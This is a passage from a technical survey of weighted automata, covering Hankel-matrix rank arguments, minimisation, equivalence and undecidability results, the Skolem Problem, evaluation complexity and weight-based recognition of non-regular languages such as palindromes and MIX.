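Subtracting from each row the one above it leaves the first row unchanged and turns the others into (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). These three are independent, and the first row is independent of them because only it has a nonzero last entry. The same subtraction works for every n, because increasing i by one raises the maximum only in the columns where j is no larger than the old i. These blocks are therefore invertible at every size from 2 upwards. The earlier proof, which used the absolute value of |w|_a − |w|_b, showed only that no automaton exists. The blocks also show that the number of states needed grows at least linearly with the length of the strings.

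The fraction of a's, |w|_a / |w|, never exceeds 1, so a growth bound can't exclude it. In row aⁱ and column bʲ its entry is i/(i + j). Let i and j run from 1 to n, which avoids having to define the fraction for the empty string. Dividing row i by i does not affect invertibility, and leaves the entries 1/(i + j). Suppose some combination of the columns were zero, so that

c₁/(x + 1) + … + c_n/(x + n) = 0 for x = 1, …, n.

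Multiplying by (x + 1)(x + 2) ⋯ (x + n) turns the left-hand side into a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with n zeros, so it is zero everywhere. At x = −k, every term is zero except the one with c_k, which equals c_k times a nonzero number, so c_k must be 0. The columns are therefore independent, and no weighted automaton computes the fraction, although a softmax attention layer can output it. The same argument with the entries 1/(i + j + 1) gives a second proof for 1/(|w| + 1). This proof needs no extra theorem for irrational weights.

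These blocks are invertible but close to singular. For i/(i + j), the determinants at sizes 1 to 4 are 1/2, 1/36, 1/7200 and 1/17,640,000. In rounded arithmetic, a large block can easily appear to have low rank. The identity blocks for aⁿbⁿ do not have this problem, since their determinant is always 1.

### What a finite table can prove

The rank of any finite block of the Hankel matrix is a lower bound on the number of states, but no finite block gives an upper bound by itself. For example, the function that is 1 on the string a²⁰ and 0 on all others needs 21 states, but its block for prefixes and suffixes of up to nine symbols contains only zeros.

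The construction can also go wrong without any warning. Consider |w|_a² on strings of a's, with ε and a as prefixes and suffixes. The blocks are B = [0, 1 ; 1, 4] and B_a = [1, 4 ; 4, 9]. B is invertible, so the formulas return a two-state automaton with M_a = [0, 1 ; −7, 4]. Its state vector goes through

(0, 1) → (1, 4) → (4, 9) → (9, 8) → (8, −31).

The outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9 are correct, but the next one is 8 instead of 16. The construction is valid only if two rows generate the whole table, but the table has rank 3. Adding aa to the prefixes and suffixes gives a 3 × 3 block with determinant −8, and applying the formulas to this block gives a correct automaton.

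An upper bound therefore requires some knowledge of f beyond the table, such as a formula for f(ps) as a sum of r products or a known limit d on the number of states. Kiefer's arguments show that, with a limit of d states, all prefixes and suffixes of length at most d − 1 are enough to reach the full rank. Let V_k be the space spanned by the state vectors after strings of length at most k. If V_{k+1} = V_k, applying the transition matrices again adds nothing new, so the space stops growing. Its dimension is at most d, and the initial vector accounts for the first dimension, so the space can grow at most d − 1 more times. The same holds for the suffix vectors. The binary value has a known two-state automaton, so prefixes and suffixes of length at most 1 suffice for it.

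A finite table of values can't prove that f has no automaton either. The function that matches the table and is 0 on all other strings is a polynomial, so it has an automaton. The proofs for aⁿbⁿ, the maximum and the fraction of a's work because we know the entries for every i and j.

### Weights without subtraction

The binary value has a two-state automaton with natural-number weights, but the construction from the table gave it the weight −2. If we allow only nonnegative weights, no finite set of rows generates the table at all. Suppose row p, with value v, were a combination of rows with values v₁, …, v_m and nonnegative coefficients c₁, …, c_m. Comparing the columns for 0 and 1 gives

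c₁v₁ + … + c_m v_m = v and c₁ + … + c_m = 1.

So v would be a weighted average of v₁, …, v_m and could not exceed the largest of them. Since v can be as large as we like, finitely many rows are never enough. Daviaud and Johnson (2023), in *Feasibility of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring*, give the example of the function that returns 2ⁿ − 1 (n ones in binary) on aⁿ and 0 on strings with other symbols. When the weights must be natural numbers, a learning algorithm that takes its states from the rows of the table never finishes on this function.

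There is a version of the theorem for every semiring, which Droste and Kuske credit to Fliess and Gérard Jacob. By this version, f has an automaton exactly when there are finitely many functions g₁, …, g_d such that f is a linear combination of them and, for each i and each symbol σ, so is the shifted function that sends s to g_i(σs). Given an automaton, we can take g_i to be what it computes when it starts in state i with weight 1. Given the functions, the coefficients of the shifts are the transition weights. For the binary value, g₁(s) = val(s) and g₂(s) = 2^{|s|} work, because

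g₁(0s) = g₁(s), g₁(1s) = g₁(s) + g₂(s) and g₂(0s) = g₂(1s) = 2g₂(s).

However, g₂ is not a row of the table. It is row 1 minus row ε, so obtaining it from the rows requires subtraction. This is not a problem over a field. As Daviaud and Johnson explain, the rows then lie in the space spanned by g₁, …, g_d, and every subspace of a finite-dimensional space has a finite basis. Over other semirings, a set closed under sums and multiples can need infinitely many generators even if it lies inside a set generated by two elements.

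Daviaud and Johnson give a similar example with maximum as addition and ordinary addition as multiplication. Their function is the length of the longest block of consecutive a's, and an automaton with three states computes it. A path skips the start of the string in the first state, adds 1 for each a of a single block in the second, and skips the rest in the third. Every state can be initial or final with weight 0, so the maximum over all paths is the length of the longest block. A linear combination of rows is the maximum of several rows, each shifted by a constant. Suppose row aᵐ were such a combination of rows from a fixed finite set. On the suffix baᴺ with N very large, all these rows have the value N, so none of the constants can be positive. On the empty suffix, the combination is then at most the length of the longest block in any of the prefixes that label the fixed rows. Row aᵐ has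 the value m there, so the two can't be equal if m is larger than that length.

Finitely many rows can also generate all the rows when no finite set of columns generates all the columns, which never happens over a field. Let f(w) be 2 raised to the number of times that the first symbol of w occurs in w, with f(ε) = 0. Over the natural numbers, the rows for ε, a and b generate all the others, since the row for any string that starts with a is a power of 2 times row a, and likewise for b. In the column for bʲ, the entry in row b is 2ʲ times the entry in row a. In any nonzero sum of finitely many columns with natural-number coefficients, this ratio is at most the largest ratio in those columns, so no finite set of columns generates all the others.

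Even when finitely many rows suffice, finding the right coefficients can be hard. Daviaud and Johnson study the function that counts how often a string's first symbol occurs in the string, using integer weights with maximum as addition. Finitely many rows generate its table, but for any finite set of suffixes, some coefficients fit the table on those suffixes and still give a wrong automaton. This cannot happen over a field, because B is invertible and so r suitable suffixes determine the coefficients uniquely.

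### Alice and Bob

By the rank theorem, a function f from strings to a field has a weighted automaton exactly when f(ps) is a sum of a fixed number of products A_i(p)B_i(s). Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues (2026) show in *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* that f also has an automaton if two parties can compute it with a much less restricted protocol. We cut a string w into two parts and give the first part, p, to Alice and the second, s, to Bob. They take turns sending messages, and the number of rounds is the same for all strings. Each message is either a bit or an element of the field. Both have unlimited computing power, so Alice's first bit can be the answer to an undecidable question about p. The last message is the output, and it must equal f(w) wherever we cut the string.

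Alice and Bob may add and multiply the numbers they have received, but they can't read them or base later decisions on them. Otherwise, Alice could encode all of p in a single number, and Bob could decode it and compute any function. The binary value needs only three numbers. Alice sends val(p), Bob sends 2^{|s|} and val(s), and together they form val(p) · 2^{|s|} + val(s).

Bojańczyk and colleagues prove that, over a field, such protocols compute exactly the functions that have weighted automata. The players may multiply numbers freely, as automata with polynomial updates do, and those automata can compute the double exponential, which a weighted automaton can't. The protocols can't compute such functions because they must give the same output for every cut.

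The proof turns an arbitrary protocol into a sum of products. Only finitely many sequences of bits are possible, so Alice and Bob can each announce at the start what they would send in response to every sequence, and one round is enough. They can then replace the bits with numbers by sending, for each possible bit message, a 1 if it is the actual message and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying by these numbers removes the cases that did not occur, so the output is now a fixed polynomial in the numbers from both players. Collecting Alice's factors in each term into one number and Bob's into another gives f(ps) = A₁(p)B₁(s) + … + A_r(p)B_r(s), where r is the number of terms. The Hankel matrix therefore has rank at most r, and f has an automaton. Conversely, if f has an automaton, Alice can send the entries of M_pα and Bob those of βᵀM_s.

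Letting a weighted automaton over a field move back and forth over its input therefore doesn't let it compute any more functions, because a protocol can simulate such a two-way machine. The result depends on which operations the players may use. If division were allowed, Alice could send |p| and Bob |s| + 1, and they could compute 1/(|w| + 1) by adding the two numbers and inverting the sum. Bojańczyk and colleagues do not know which functions protocols with division can compute. They also exclude equality tests, because even one would let the players compute the function that is 1 where a given weighted automaton returns 0, and 0 elsewhere.

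The equivalence fails for some semirings that are not fields. Bojańczyk and colleagues repeat a counterexample in which the weights are sets of strings, with union as addition and concatenation as multiplication. The function sends each string w to the set containing only the reversal of w. When w is split into a prefix p and a suffix s, Alice reverses p, Bob reverses s, and they multiply the two results with Bob's first. A weighted automaton must multiply its weights in reading order, and none computes this function.

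That example depends on noncommutative multiplication, and it is still unknown whether the equivalence holds for all commutative semirings. The reduction to a sum of products also works for commutative semirings, so every row of the Hankel matrix is a combination of B₁, …, B_r. But the rank theorem for general semirings also requires the shifted functions B_i(σs) to be combinations of B₁, …, B_r, and a protocol does not guarantee this. For general semirings, Bojańczyk and colleagues conjecture that protocols correspond to two-way weighted automata, but say they have no evidence for it yet.

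## Minimising and comparing weighted automata

The Hankel matrix of a function gives the smallest possible number of states, but someone who already has an automaton can minimise it without building that matrix. The method goes back to Schützenberger's 1961 paper and works over any field. It first restricts the automaton to the space that its state vectors span, then merges state vectors that lead to the same output on every continuation.

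### The two reductions

There are infinitely many strings w, but a short search finds a basis for the space V that all the state vectors M_wα span:

1. Put α into the basis and into a queue.
2. Take a vector h from the queue and compute M_σh for every symbol σ.
3. If a result is not a linear combination of the basis vectors, add it to the basis and to the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

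At the end, every M_σ maps V into itself, so no string leads outside it. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors. Because M_σ sends each column of F to a combination of columns, there is exactly one matrix M′_σ with M_σF = FM′_σ. In the same way, α = Fα′ for exactly one vector α′. With β′ = Fᵀβ we get

βᵀM_wα = βᵀM_wFα′ = βᵀFM′_wα′ = β′ᵀM′_wα′,

so the new automaton computes the same function and has one state for each basis vector.

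The second reduction runs the same search on the row vectors βᵀM_s, starting from βᵀ and multiplying by the matrices on the right. Let the rows of B be the basis it finds. If two state vectors h and h′ satisfy Bh = Bh′, they give the same output on every continuation s, so storing Bh is enough. The new matrices M″_σ satisfy BM_σ = M″_σB, the new initial vector is Bα, and the new final vector β″ satisfies β″ᵀB = βᵀ.

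Suppose r states remain after both reductions. Then the state vectors after all prefixes span the r-dimensional space, and so do the row vectors for all suffixes. If we choose r linearly independent vectors of each kind, the matching block of the Hankel matrix is a product of two invertible r × r matrices. The Hankel matrix therefore has rank at least r, and by the rank theorem no automaton for the function has fewer than r states.

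For an automaton with d states, each search computes at most d · |Σ| vectors, and each vector takes about d² operations. Checking whether a vector is linearly independent of the basis also takes about d² operations if we keep the basis in echelon form, so the whole procedure takes about |Σ|d³ arithmetic operations. For floating-point arithmetic, Kiefer recommends keeping an orthonormal basis instead because it is numerically more stable.

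### From four states to three to two

Adding the two-state automata for |w|_a and −|w|_b gives a four-state automaton for |w|_a − |w|_b, with α = (0, 1, 0, 1) and β = (1, 0, −1, 0). Its state vector is (x, 1, y, 1), where x and y are the numbers of a's and b's read so far. Reading an a adds the second entry to the first, and reading a b adds the fourth to the third.

The first search starts with (0, 1, 0, 1) and finds two new vectors, (1, 1, 0, 1) after an a and (0, 1, 1, 1) after a b. The strings of length 2 lead to (2, 1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1), which are all combinations of the first three. For example, (2, 1, 0, 1) is twice (1, 1, 0, 1) minus (0, 1, 0, 1). So V has dimension 3. Its vectors all have equal second and fourth entries, and storing this entry only once gives a three-state automaton with the state vector (x, y, 1) and

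M_a = [1, 0, 1 ; 0, 1, 0 ; 0, 0, 1], M_b = [1, 0, 0 ; 0, 1, 1 ; 0, 0, 1], α = (0, 0, 1), β = (1, −1, 0).

The second search starts with the row (1, −1, 0). Multiplying it by M_a gives (1, −1, 1), which is new. Multiplying it by M_b gives (1, −1, −1), which is twice the first row minus the second. The products of (1, −1, 1) with the two matrices are (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), and these are not new either. The space therefore has dimension 2, and (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are a convenient basis for it. The new state vector is (x − y, 1), with

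M_a = [1, 1 ; 0, 1], M_b = [1, −1 ; 0, 1], α = (0, 1), β = (1, 0).

On aab, it goes through (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (2, 1) → (1, 1), and the output is 1. The three-state automaton stored x and y separately, although adding 1 to both never changes any later output.

### Minimal automata differ only by a change of basis

Suppose two minimal automata with d states compute the same function, and let h(p) and h′(p) be their state vectors after a prefix p. Choose d suffixes whose row vectors are independent in the second automaton. Let S′ be the matrix of these rows, and S the matrix of the rows for the same suffixes in the first automaton. Both automata give the same outputs, so S′h′(p) = Sh(p) for every p. Since S′ is invertible, h′(p) = Qh(p) with Q = S′⁻¹S, and the same matrix Q works for every prefix. Q is itself invertible because the vectors h′(p) span the whole space. Comparing the state vectors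 before and after one more symbol then gives

M′_σ = QM_σQ⁻¹, α′ = Qα and β′ᵀ = βᵀQ⁻¹.

The two binary-value machines have state vectors (v, 1) and (v, 2v + 1). The matrix Q = [1, 0 ; 2, 1] maps the first vector to the second, and QM_1Q⁻¹ = [0, 1 ; −2, 3] is the matrix built from the Hankel table.

Any invertible Q gives another automaton for the same function. We can multiply one state's entry by 1,000 and adjust the weights around it, or replace each entry with a linear combination of all of them. We therefore can't infer anything about the function from the size or sign of a single weight alone, or from a particular state being active. But the eigenvalues of each matrix are the same in every minimal automaton for the function. For M_0 they are 2 and 1 in both binary-value machines.

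Without division, this uniqueness fails. Droste and Kuske consider the function that is 2 on aa and 0 on all other strings, with natural-number weights. Its smallest automata are four three-state chains, which differ in whether the factor 2 is the starting weight, the stopping weight or the weight of one of the two arrows. With rational weights, halving and doubling entries turns any of these chains into any other.

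### Testing whether two automata agree

To compare an automaton for f with one for g, we build an automaton for f − g. It runs the two side by side, with the sign of g's final vector reversed, so it has d = d₁ + d₂ states. The two automata are equivalent if and only if the combined automaton returns 0 on every string, that is, if βᵀh = 0 for every h in the space V. We only need to check this for the basis vectors from the first search.

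The search also gives a string for each basis vector, and each string has length at most d − 1 by the same argument as for the prefixes of the Hankel matrix. So if the automata differ, they differ on some string shorter than the total number of states.

No smaller bound holds in general. Over the one-letter alphabet {a}, a one-state automaton computes the constant function 1, and a chain of 20 states computes the function that is 1 on strings of fewer than 20 symbols and 0 on all others. The two automata have 21 states in total and first differ on a²⁰.

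According to Kiefer, textbooks from the 1970s used the length bound to give an exponential-time test that tries every string within the bound. In 1992, Wen-Guey Tzeng published a polynomial-time algorithm whose running time grows with d⁴. Corinna Cortes, Mehryar Mohri and Ashish Rastogi, working on probabilistic automata, were among those who later reduced this to |Σ|d³.

They also studied distances between probabilistic automata, which show how far apart two distributions are when they are not equal. The sum of (f(w) − g(w))² over all strings is a good example, because the pointwise square of f − g is again rational. Let α, β and M_σ now belong to the automaton for f − g, and let N be the sum of M_σ ⊗ M_σ over all symbols. Strings of length n contribute (β ⊗ β)ᵀNⁿ(α ⊗ α) to the total. If all eigenvalues of N have absolute value less than 1, the geometric series gives

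Σ_w (f(w) − g(w))² = (β ⊗ β)ᵀ(I − N)⁻¹(α ⊗ α),

so solving one system of linear equations is enough.

*On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) gives a randomised equivalence test that runs very fast on parallel hardware and returns a string on which the automata differ, if there is one. The test works because a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point. For a given length n, we can draw a random number for each symbol at each position. At each position, we multiply each matrix M_σ by its number and add the results, and then we multiply the n sums together. This gives the value of a polynomial in which each string of length n has its own term, with the string's weight as the coefficient. A nonzero value therefore proves that some string of length n has a nonzero weight.

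The test depends on linear updates. Clemente proves that equivalence remains decidable for several classes of automata whose updates multiply state variables, but for one of these classes the worst-case running time is known to grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a weighted automaton and a recurrent language model with one layer of ReLU units compute the same function. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and this nonlinearity lets such a network simulate any Turing machine in exact arithmetic.

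### Questions that no algorithm can answer

No algorithm can decide whether some string has weight zero, although we can decide whether every string does. The proof of undecidability uses Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a finite list of pairs of strings (u_i, v_i), and we must decide whether some nonempty sequence of indices gives the same string when we join the u's as when we join the v's. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm solves all instances.

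We write the strings with the digits 1 and 2 and read them as numbers in base 3. Because no digit is 0, different strings have different values. The automaton reads a sequence of indices w and keeps the state vector (x, y, 1), where x is the value of the concatenated u's read so far and y is the value of the concatenated v's. Reading i changes x to 3^{|u_i|}x + val(u_i), and y in the same way, so the update is linear in the state vector. The automaton outputs g(w) = x − y, except on the empty sequence, where it outputs 1; this exception takes one more state. Then g(w) = 0 exactly when w solves the instance.

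For example, let symbol a stand for the pair (1, 12) and b for (22, 2). On ab the state vector goes through

(0, 0, 1) → (1, 5, 1) → (17, 17, 1),

and both joined strings are 122. An algorithm that could decide whether some string has weight zero would thus solve Post's problem, even if it worked only for four-state automata with integer weights.

The threshold question is undecidable for the same reason. The function 1 − g(w)² is also rational, and because g takes integer values, it is positive exactly when g(w) = 0. So no algorithm can decide whether some string has a weight above 0. In both cases, a search through all strings will eventually find one that qualifies if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. If the weights are nonnegative, the zero question is decidable, because the strings with nonzero weight then form a regular language.

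Daniel Krob proved that over the tropical semiring, even whether two weighted automata compute the same function is undecidable. His proof encodes Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has integer solutions. Droste and Kuske present a much shorter proof by Thomas Colcombet, which uses maximum as the semiring's addition. It starts from two-counter machines, for which no algorithm can decide whether a given machine accepts a given number.

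We write the history of such a machine as a string w in which blocks of a's and b's record the counters after each instruction. An ordinary finite automaton can check the order of the instructions but not the lengths of the blocks. Suppose the machine should copy a block of k a's unchanged and the next block has l a's. One path gives each a weight 0 in the first block and 2 in the second, and every other symbol weight 1. Its total is |w| + l − k. Another path swaps the 0 and the 2, so its total is |w| + k − l. If the automaton has similar paths for every pair of blocks to be compared, the maximum total r(w) is |w| when all the counters are right and larger when any is wrong.

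We now compare two functions, f and g. The value f(w) is the larger of r(w) and |w| + 1. The value g(w) is r(w) if w has the form of an accepting history starting from m, and f(w) otherwise. Weighted automata can compute both. The functions differ only on an accepting history from m that has no errors, so they are equal exactly when the machine does not accept m.

### One letter: the Skolem Problem

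The proof for the zero question needs at least two symbols. Over a one-letter alphabet, f(aⁿ) = βᵀMⁿα for a single matrix M. Every d × d matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, which expresses Mᵈ through lower powers, so the outputs u_n = f(aⁿ) satisfy a linear recurrence

u_{n+d} = c_{d−1}u_{n+d−1} + … + c₀u_n.

Conversely, every sequence with such a recurrence can be computed by an automaton whose d states hold d consecutive values. The order of a sequence is the length of its shortest recurrence.

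The Skolem Problem, which has been open for almost a century, is to decide whether u_n = 0 for some n. By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the set of zeros consists of finitely many complete arithmetic progressions and a finite set of other positions. But Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* that no known proof shows how to compute the finite set, so we cannot tell when to stop searching for a zero.

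If the roots λ_j of the characteristic equation are all different, the sequence has the form u_n = Σ_j c_jλ_jⁿ. If one root has a larger absolute value than all the others, its term eventually outweighs the rest combined, and u_n is never zero after that. The hard cases have several roots tied for the largest absolute value, usually complex ones, whose terms rotate at different speeds and may almost cancel. For sequences in which no quotient of two different roots is a root of unity, *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) gives the current limit as three roots tied for the largest absolute value.

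An algorithm has existed since the 1980s for all sequences of order up to 4, and a recent improvement runs in randomised polynomial time with one-sided error. Order 5 is still open, and Bacik and colleagues give an integer sequence of order 6 that they cannot settle. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of computer science and mathematics proofs that an OpenAI model produced that autumn, has no heading for the problem. In November, *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still described it as open.

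Several results depend on unproved conjectures. Under one of them, if a sequence with distinct roots, extended to negative n, has no zero, then its terms are all nonzero modulo some m. For example, 2ⁿ − 7 is never zero, because modulo 7 it only takes the values 1, 2 and 4. The conjecture would be false without the extension to negative n. The Fibonacci sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 3 has no zeros, but the term before its start is 0, and since the sequence is periodic modulo every m, some later term is 0 modulo m. If the conjecture holds, we can decide whether such an extended sequence has a zero by searching for a zero and a suitable modulus at the same time, since one of the searches must succeed. A stronger form of a conjecture about gaps between primes would give an algorithm for every sequence, but *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026)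 calls this algorithm impractical.

For a one-letter alphabet, the threshold question is whether u_n ≥ 0 for all n, which is called the Positivity Problem. It is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem, because an integer sequence u_n has no zero exactly when u_n² − 1 is never negative. Algorithms exist up to order 5, and up to order 9 if the roots are all different. Bacik and colleagues explain that an algorithm for order 6 would require substantial new results on how closely fractions can approximate certain transcendental numbers.

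### When one path is enough

A weighted automaton is deterministic if it has one initial state and at most one arrow per symbol from each state. Evaluating it means following a single path, which requires storing only the current state and one number. Some functions have no deterministic automaton. Over the rationals, for example, every automaton that computes |w|_a has several accepting paths on some strings.

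Determinisation is the problem of deciding whether a weighted automaton has an equivalent deterministic one. Almagor, Jecker and colleagues (2026) summarise the known results in *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring*. Over the rationals, the problem is decidable and takes polynomial time for one-letter alphabets, but its exact complexity for larger alphabets is unresolved. Over the tropical semiring with integer weights, researchers proved it decidable only recently, although Mohri had posed the problem in the 1990s. A more general problem is to find how few registers are enough for a machine that follows a single path but may update several numbers, called registers. This problem is also decidable over the rationals, but it is undecidable over the tropical semiring.

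For one-letter tropical automata, Almagor and colleagues prove that both problems are coNP-complete. A "no" answer therefore has a proof checkable in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would imply P = NP. In their proof, they rewrite an automaton with d states as the minimum of at most d deterministic ones, each with at most 2d² + d states. This works because a minimum-weight long path takes almost all its steps on a cycle with the lowest average weight per step.

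Suppose that, over a one-letter alphabet, one component gives every string a weight of 1 per symbol, and a second accepts only strings of even length and gives them a weight of 1 per two symbols. The minimum weight of a string of length n is then n/2 if n is even and n if n is odd. No deterministic automaton over this alphabet can compute this minimum, because it eventually repeats a single cycle, so its weight grows at the same average rate for even and odd lengths.

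### How fast we can evaluate an automaton

The usual evaluation method goes through all the arrows for each symbol, so its running time is proportional to the number of arrows times the length of the string. Chistikov, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Weighted Automata*, show that the same method is faster if no string has more than k accepting paths. They first remove every state that is unreachable or has no path to acceptance, and then follow arrows only from states whose current weight is not zero. If more than k of these arrows led to the same state, some string beginning with the symbols read so far would have more than k accepting paths. Each symbol therefore takes at most kd steps, where d is the number of states. With 1,000 states and k = 1, this is at most 1,000 steps per symbol, whereas an automaton of this size can have up to a million arrows for one symbol. The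 count treats each addition or multiplication as one step, however many digits the numbers have.

No one knows whether a substantially faster method exists for all automata, even over the Boolean semiring, where evaluating means deciding whether an ordinary automaton accepts. For automata with about as many arrows as states, a much faster algorithm would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. It would also refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm for the satisfiability problem for logical formulas is much faster than trying all assignments. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's models proved the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis false. Because the strong version implies the ordinary one, it no longer supports the lower bound, but the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis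 could still be true.

For automata with many arrows, the evidence comes from graph problems. Evaluating an automaton with 4n states on a string of n + 2 symbols is at least as hard as finding a triangle in a graph with n vertices, and the best algorithms for finding triangles take about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. A proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* lowers the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, whereas the usual method of evaluating these automata takes on the order of n³ steps.

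Chistikov and colleagues also compare ordinary automata with automata over the field of two elements, which accept a string if the number of accepting paths is odd. If an ordinary automaton's number of accepting paths grows at most polynomially with the length of the string w, a randomised construction turns it into an automaton over the two-element field that is larger by a factor of only about log |w|. The new automaton never accepts a string that the original rejects. If the original accepts a string, the new one accepts it with probability at least 1/4, so repeating the construction makes errors rare. A faster algorithm for automata over the two-element field would therefore also give a faster one for these ordinary automata.

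## Recognising non-regular languages by testing the weight

A weighted automaton returns a number, so to recognise a language we also need a rule that turns the number into yes or no. In *Context-Free Recognition with Weighted Automata* (2000), Corinna Cortes and Mehryar Mohri proposed choosing a set S of weights and accepting a string if its weight lies in S. Over the Boolean semiring with S = {1}, this is ordinary acceptance. The zero test uses S = {0}, and the threshold test uses the set of all positive numbers.

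S has to be simple, because an unrestricted S would let a weighted automaton recognise any language, even an undecidable one. If the binary-value machine starts with v = 1 instead of v = 0, it returns the value of the string with an extra 1 in front, so different strings get different numbers. For any language, we could then let S be the set of numbers assigned to its strings. For this reason, Rao and Vinay, in *Quantum Finite Automata and Weighted Automata*, include the time to check membership in S in the running time. When S contains a single weight, this check takes constant time, as Mohri (2001) notes in *Language Processing with Weighted Transducers*.

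### Why outputs of 0 and 1 are not enough

A weighted automaton could also answer directly by returning 1 for strings in the language and 0 for all others. Over the reals, this recognises only regular languages, by the theorem of Schützenberger and Sontag on series with finitely many values. If the Hankel matrix has rank r, the state vector built from it consists of r outputs. A series with k different values therefore has at most kʳ such vectors, and an ordinary finite automaton can use them as its states. For example, a ten-state weighted automaton with outputs 0 and 1 can be replaced by an ordinary automaton with at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

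Droste and Kuske present a theorem by Wang that extends this to every commutative semiring, with the semiring's zero and one as the two outputs. If the semiring has no subtraction, some map from its elements to the Boolean values 0 and 1 preserves addition and multiplication. Applying this map to every weight gives an ordinary automaton for the same language. The theorem fails without commutativity. Droste and Kuske describe a semiring of sets of strings over which every language has an automaton with outputs zero and one. For a language over two letters, the automaton has a single state, and its starting weight contains the whole language.

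To recognise a non-regular language, an automaton with real weights must therefore produce infinitely many different weights.

### Tests for a single real number

Søgaard (2008), in *On the weak generative capacity of weighted context-free grammars*, gives a two-state example for the language of all strings aⁿbⁿ. The first state has a loop on a with weight 1/2, the second has a loop on b with weight 2, and a free move leads from the first to the second. If the first b makes that move, the automaton becomes

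M_a = [1/2, 0 ; 0, 0], M_b = [0, 0 ; 2, 2], α = (1, 0), β = (1, 1).

On aabb the state vector goes through

(1, 0) → (1/2, 0) → (1/4, 0) → (0, 1/2) → (0, 1),

and the output is 1. In general, aⁱbʲ has the weight 2^{j−i}, and a string in which an a follows a b has no path and gets the weight 0. The weight is therefore 1 exactly on the strings aⁿbⁿ. The function that returns 1 on these strings and 0 elsewhere has a Hankel matrix of infinite rank, but 2^{j−i} needs only two states.

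Cortes and Mohri proved that automata over the real numbers can also recognise palindromes. For binary strings, we can compare the value v of the string with the value r of its reversal. Both have the same number of digits, so they are equal only if the two strings are equal. The state vector after t symbols is (v, r, 2ᵗ, 1), and reading a bit b changes it to

(2v + b, r + b · 2ᵗ, 2 · 2ᵗ, 1).

Each new entry is a linear combination of the old ones. The output is v − r, and we accept if it is 0. On 101 the state vector goes through

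(0, 0, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 2, 1) → (2, 1, 4, 1) → (5, 5, 8, 1),

so the output is 0 and we accept. The string 10 leads to (2, 1, 4, 1), where the output is 1, so we reject it. For an alphabet with k symbols, we can do the same in base k.

Rao and Vinay obtain a different palindrome test from a quantum automaton by Andris Ambainis and John Watrous. The test reads the string twice from left to right. On the first pass, it multiplies the state vector (1, 0, 0) by a rotation matrix A for each a and B for each b. The two matrices rotate around different axes and have entries such as 3/5 and 4/5. On the second pass, it multiplies by the inverses. If the string is a palindrome, the second pass undoes the first and the vector returns to (1, 0, 0). Otherwise, its second or third entry is not zero.

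To test both entries with one number, Rao and Vinay multiply each by e raised to a different algebraic power and add the results. If the entries are algebraic numbers, a theorem of Lindemann implies that such a sum is zero only when all the entries are zero. The same method works for any quantum automaton of this kind that has algebraic entries and accepts every string in its language with certainty.

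Zero tests over the reals are easy to combine. The weight of w under f is c exactly when f(w) − c = 0. Two functions f and g are both zero when f² + g² = 0, and at least one of them is zero when f · g = 0. All of these functions are rational if f and g are. However, a string without any accepting path has the weight 0, so a zero test accepts it. To recognise aⁿbⁿ with a zero test on |w|_a − |w|_b, we must therefore add a penalty for strings in the wrong order:

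(|w|_a − |w|_b)² + q(w) = 0,

where q(w) is 1 if some a follows a b and 0 otherwise.

### Comparing more than two counts

Context-free grammars can compare two counts, as in aⁿbⁿ, but no such grammar generates the strings with equally many a's, b's and c's in any order. Linguists call this language MIX. Søgaard recognises it with a four-state automaton that reads the string in groups of three symbols. Each a contributes the weight 1/8, each b 1/125 and each c 1/729, and the end of each group contributes 90³. A string with 3k symbols, of which A are a's, B are b's and C are c's, then has as its weight the cube of

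2^{k−A} · 5^{k−B} · 9^{k−C}.

Since 2, 5 and 9 have no prime factors in common, this is 1 only if A = B = C = k.

The same idea needs only one state if we give a the weight 2, b the weight 3 and c the weight 1/6. The weight of a string is then 2^{A−C} · 3^{B−C}, which is 1 exactly when the three counts agree. We can also avoid prime factors altogether and test whether

(|w|_a − |w|_b)² + (|w|_b − |w|_c)² = 0.

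Let x and y be the two differences. Four states are enough, with the state vector (x² + y², x, y, 1). An a raises x by 1, a b lowers x and raises y, and a c lowers y. On cab the state vector goes through

(0, 0, 0, 1) → (1, 0, −1, 1) → (2, 1, −1, 1) → (0, 0, 0, 1),

and we accept. On abb it ends at (5, −1, 2, 1), and we reject.

Søgaard reports that Cortes and Mohri had already used products of semirings to recognise certain context-sensitive languages that are not context-free. Each weight in such a product is a pair, and the automaton adds and multiplies the two parts separately. For MIX, the first part could be 2^{|w|_a − |w|_b} and the second 2^{|w|_b − |w|_c}, and the automaton would accept a string when its weight is (1, 1). Over the reals, a sum of squares combines both conditions into one number, so MIX doesn't need pairs, but the tropical semiring has no such sum.

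### Balanced brackets over the tropical semiring

Cortes and Mohri used the tropical semiring to recognise the one-bracket Dyck language, the set of balanced strings of one kind of bracket. Let s_t be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first t symbols of a string of length n. The string is balanced if s_n = 0 and no s_t is negative.

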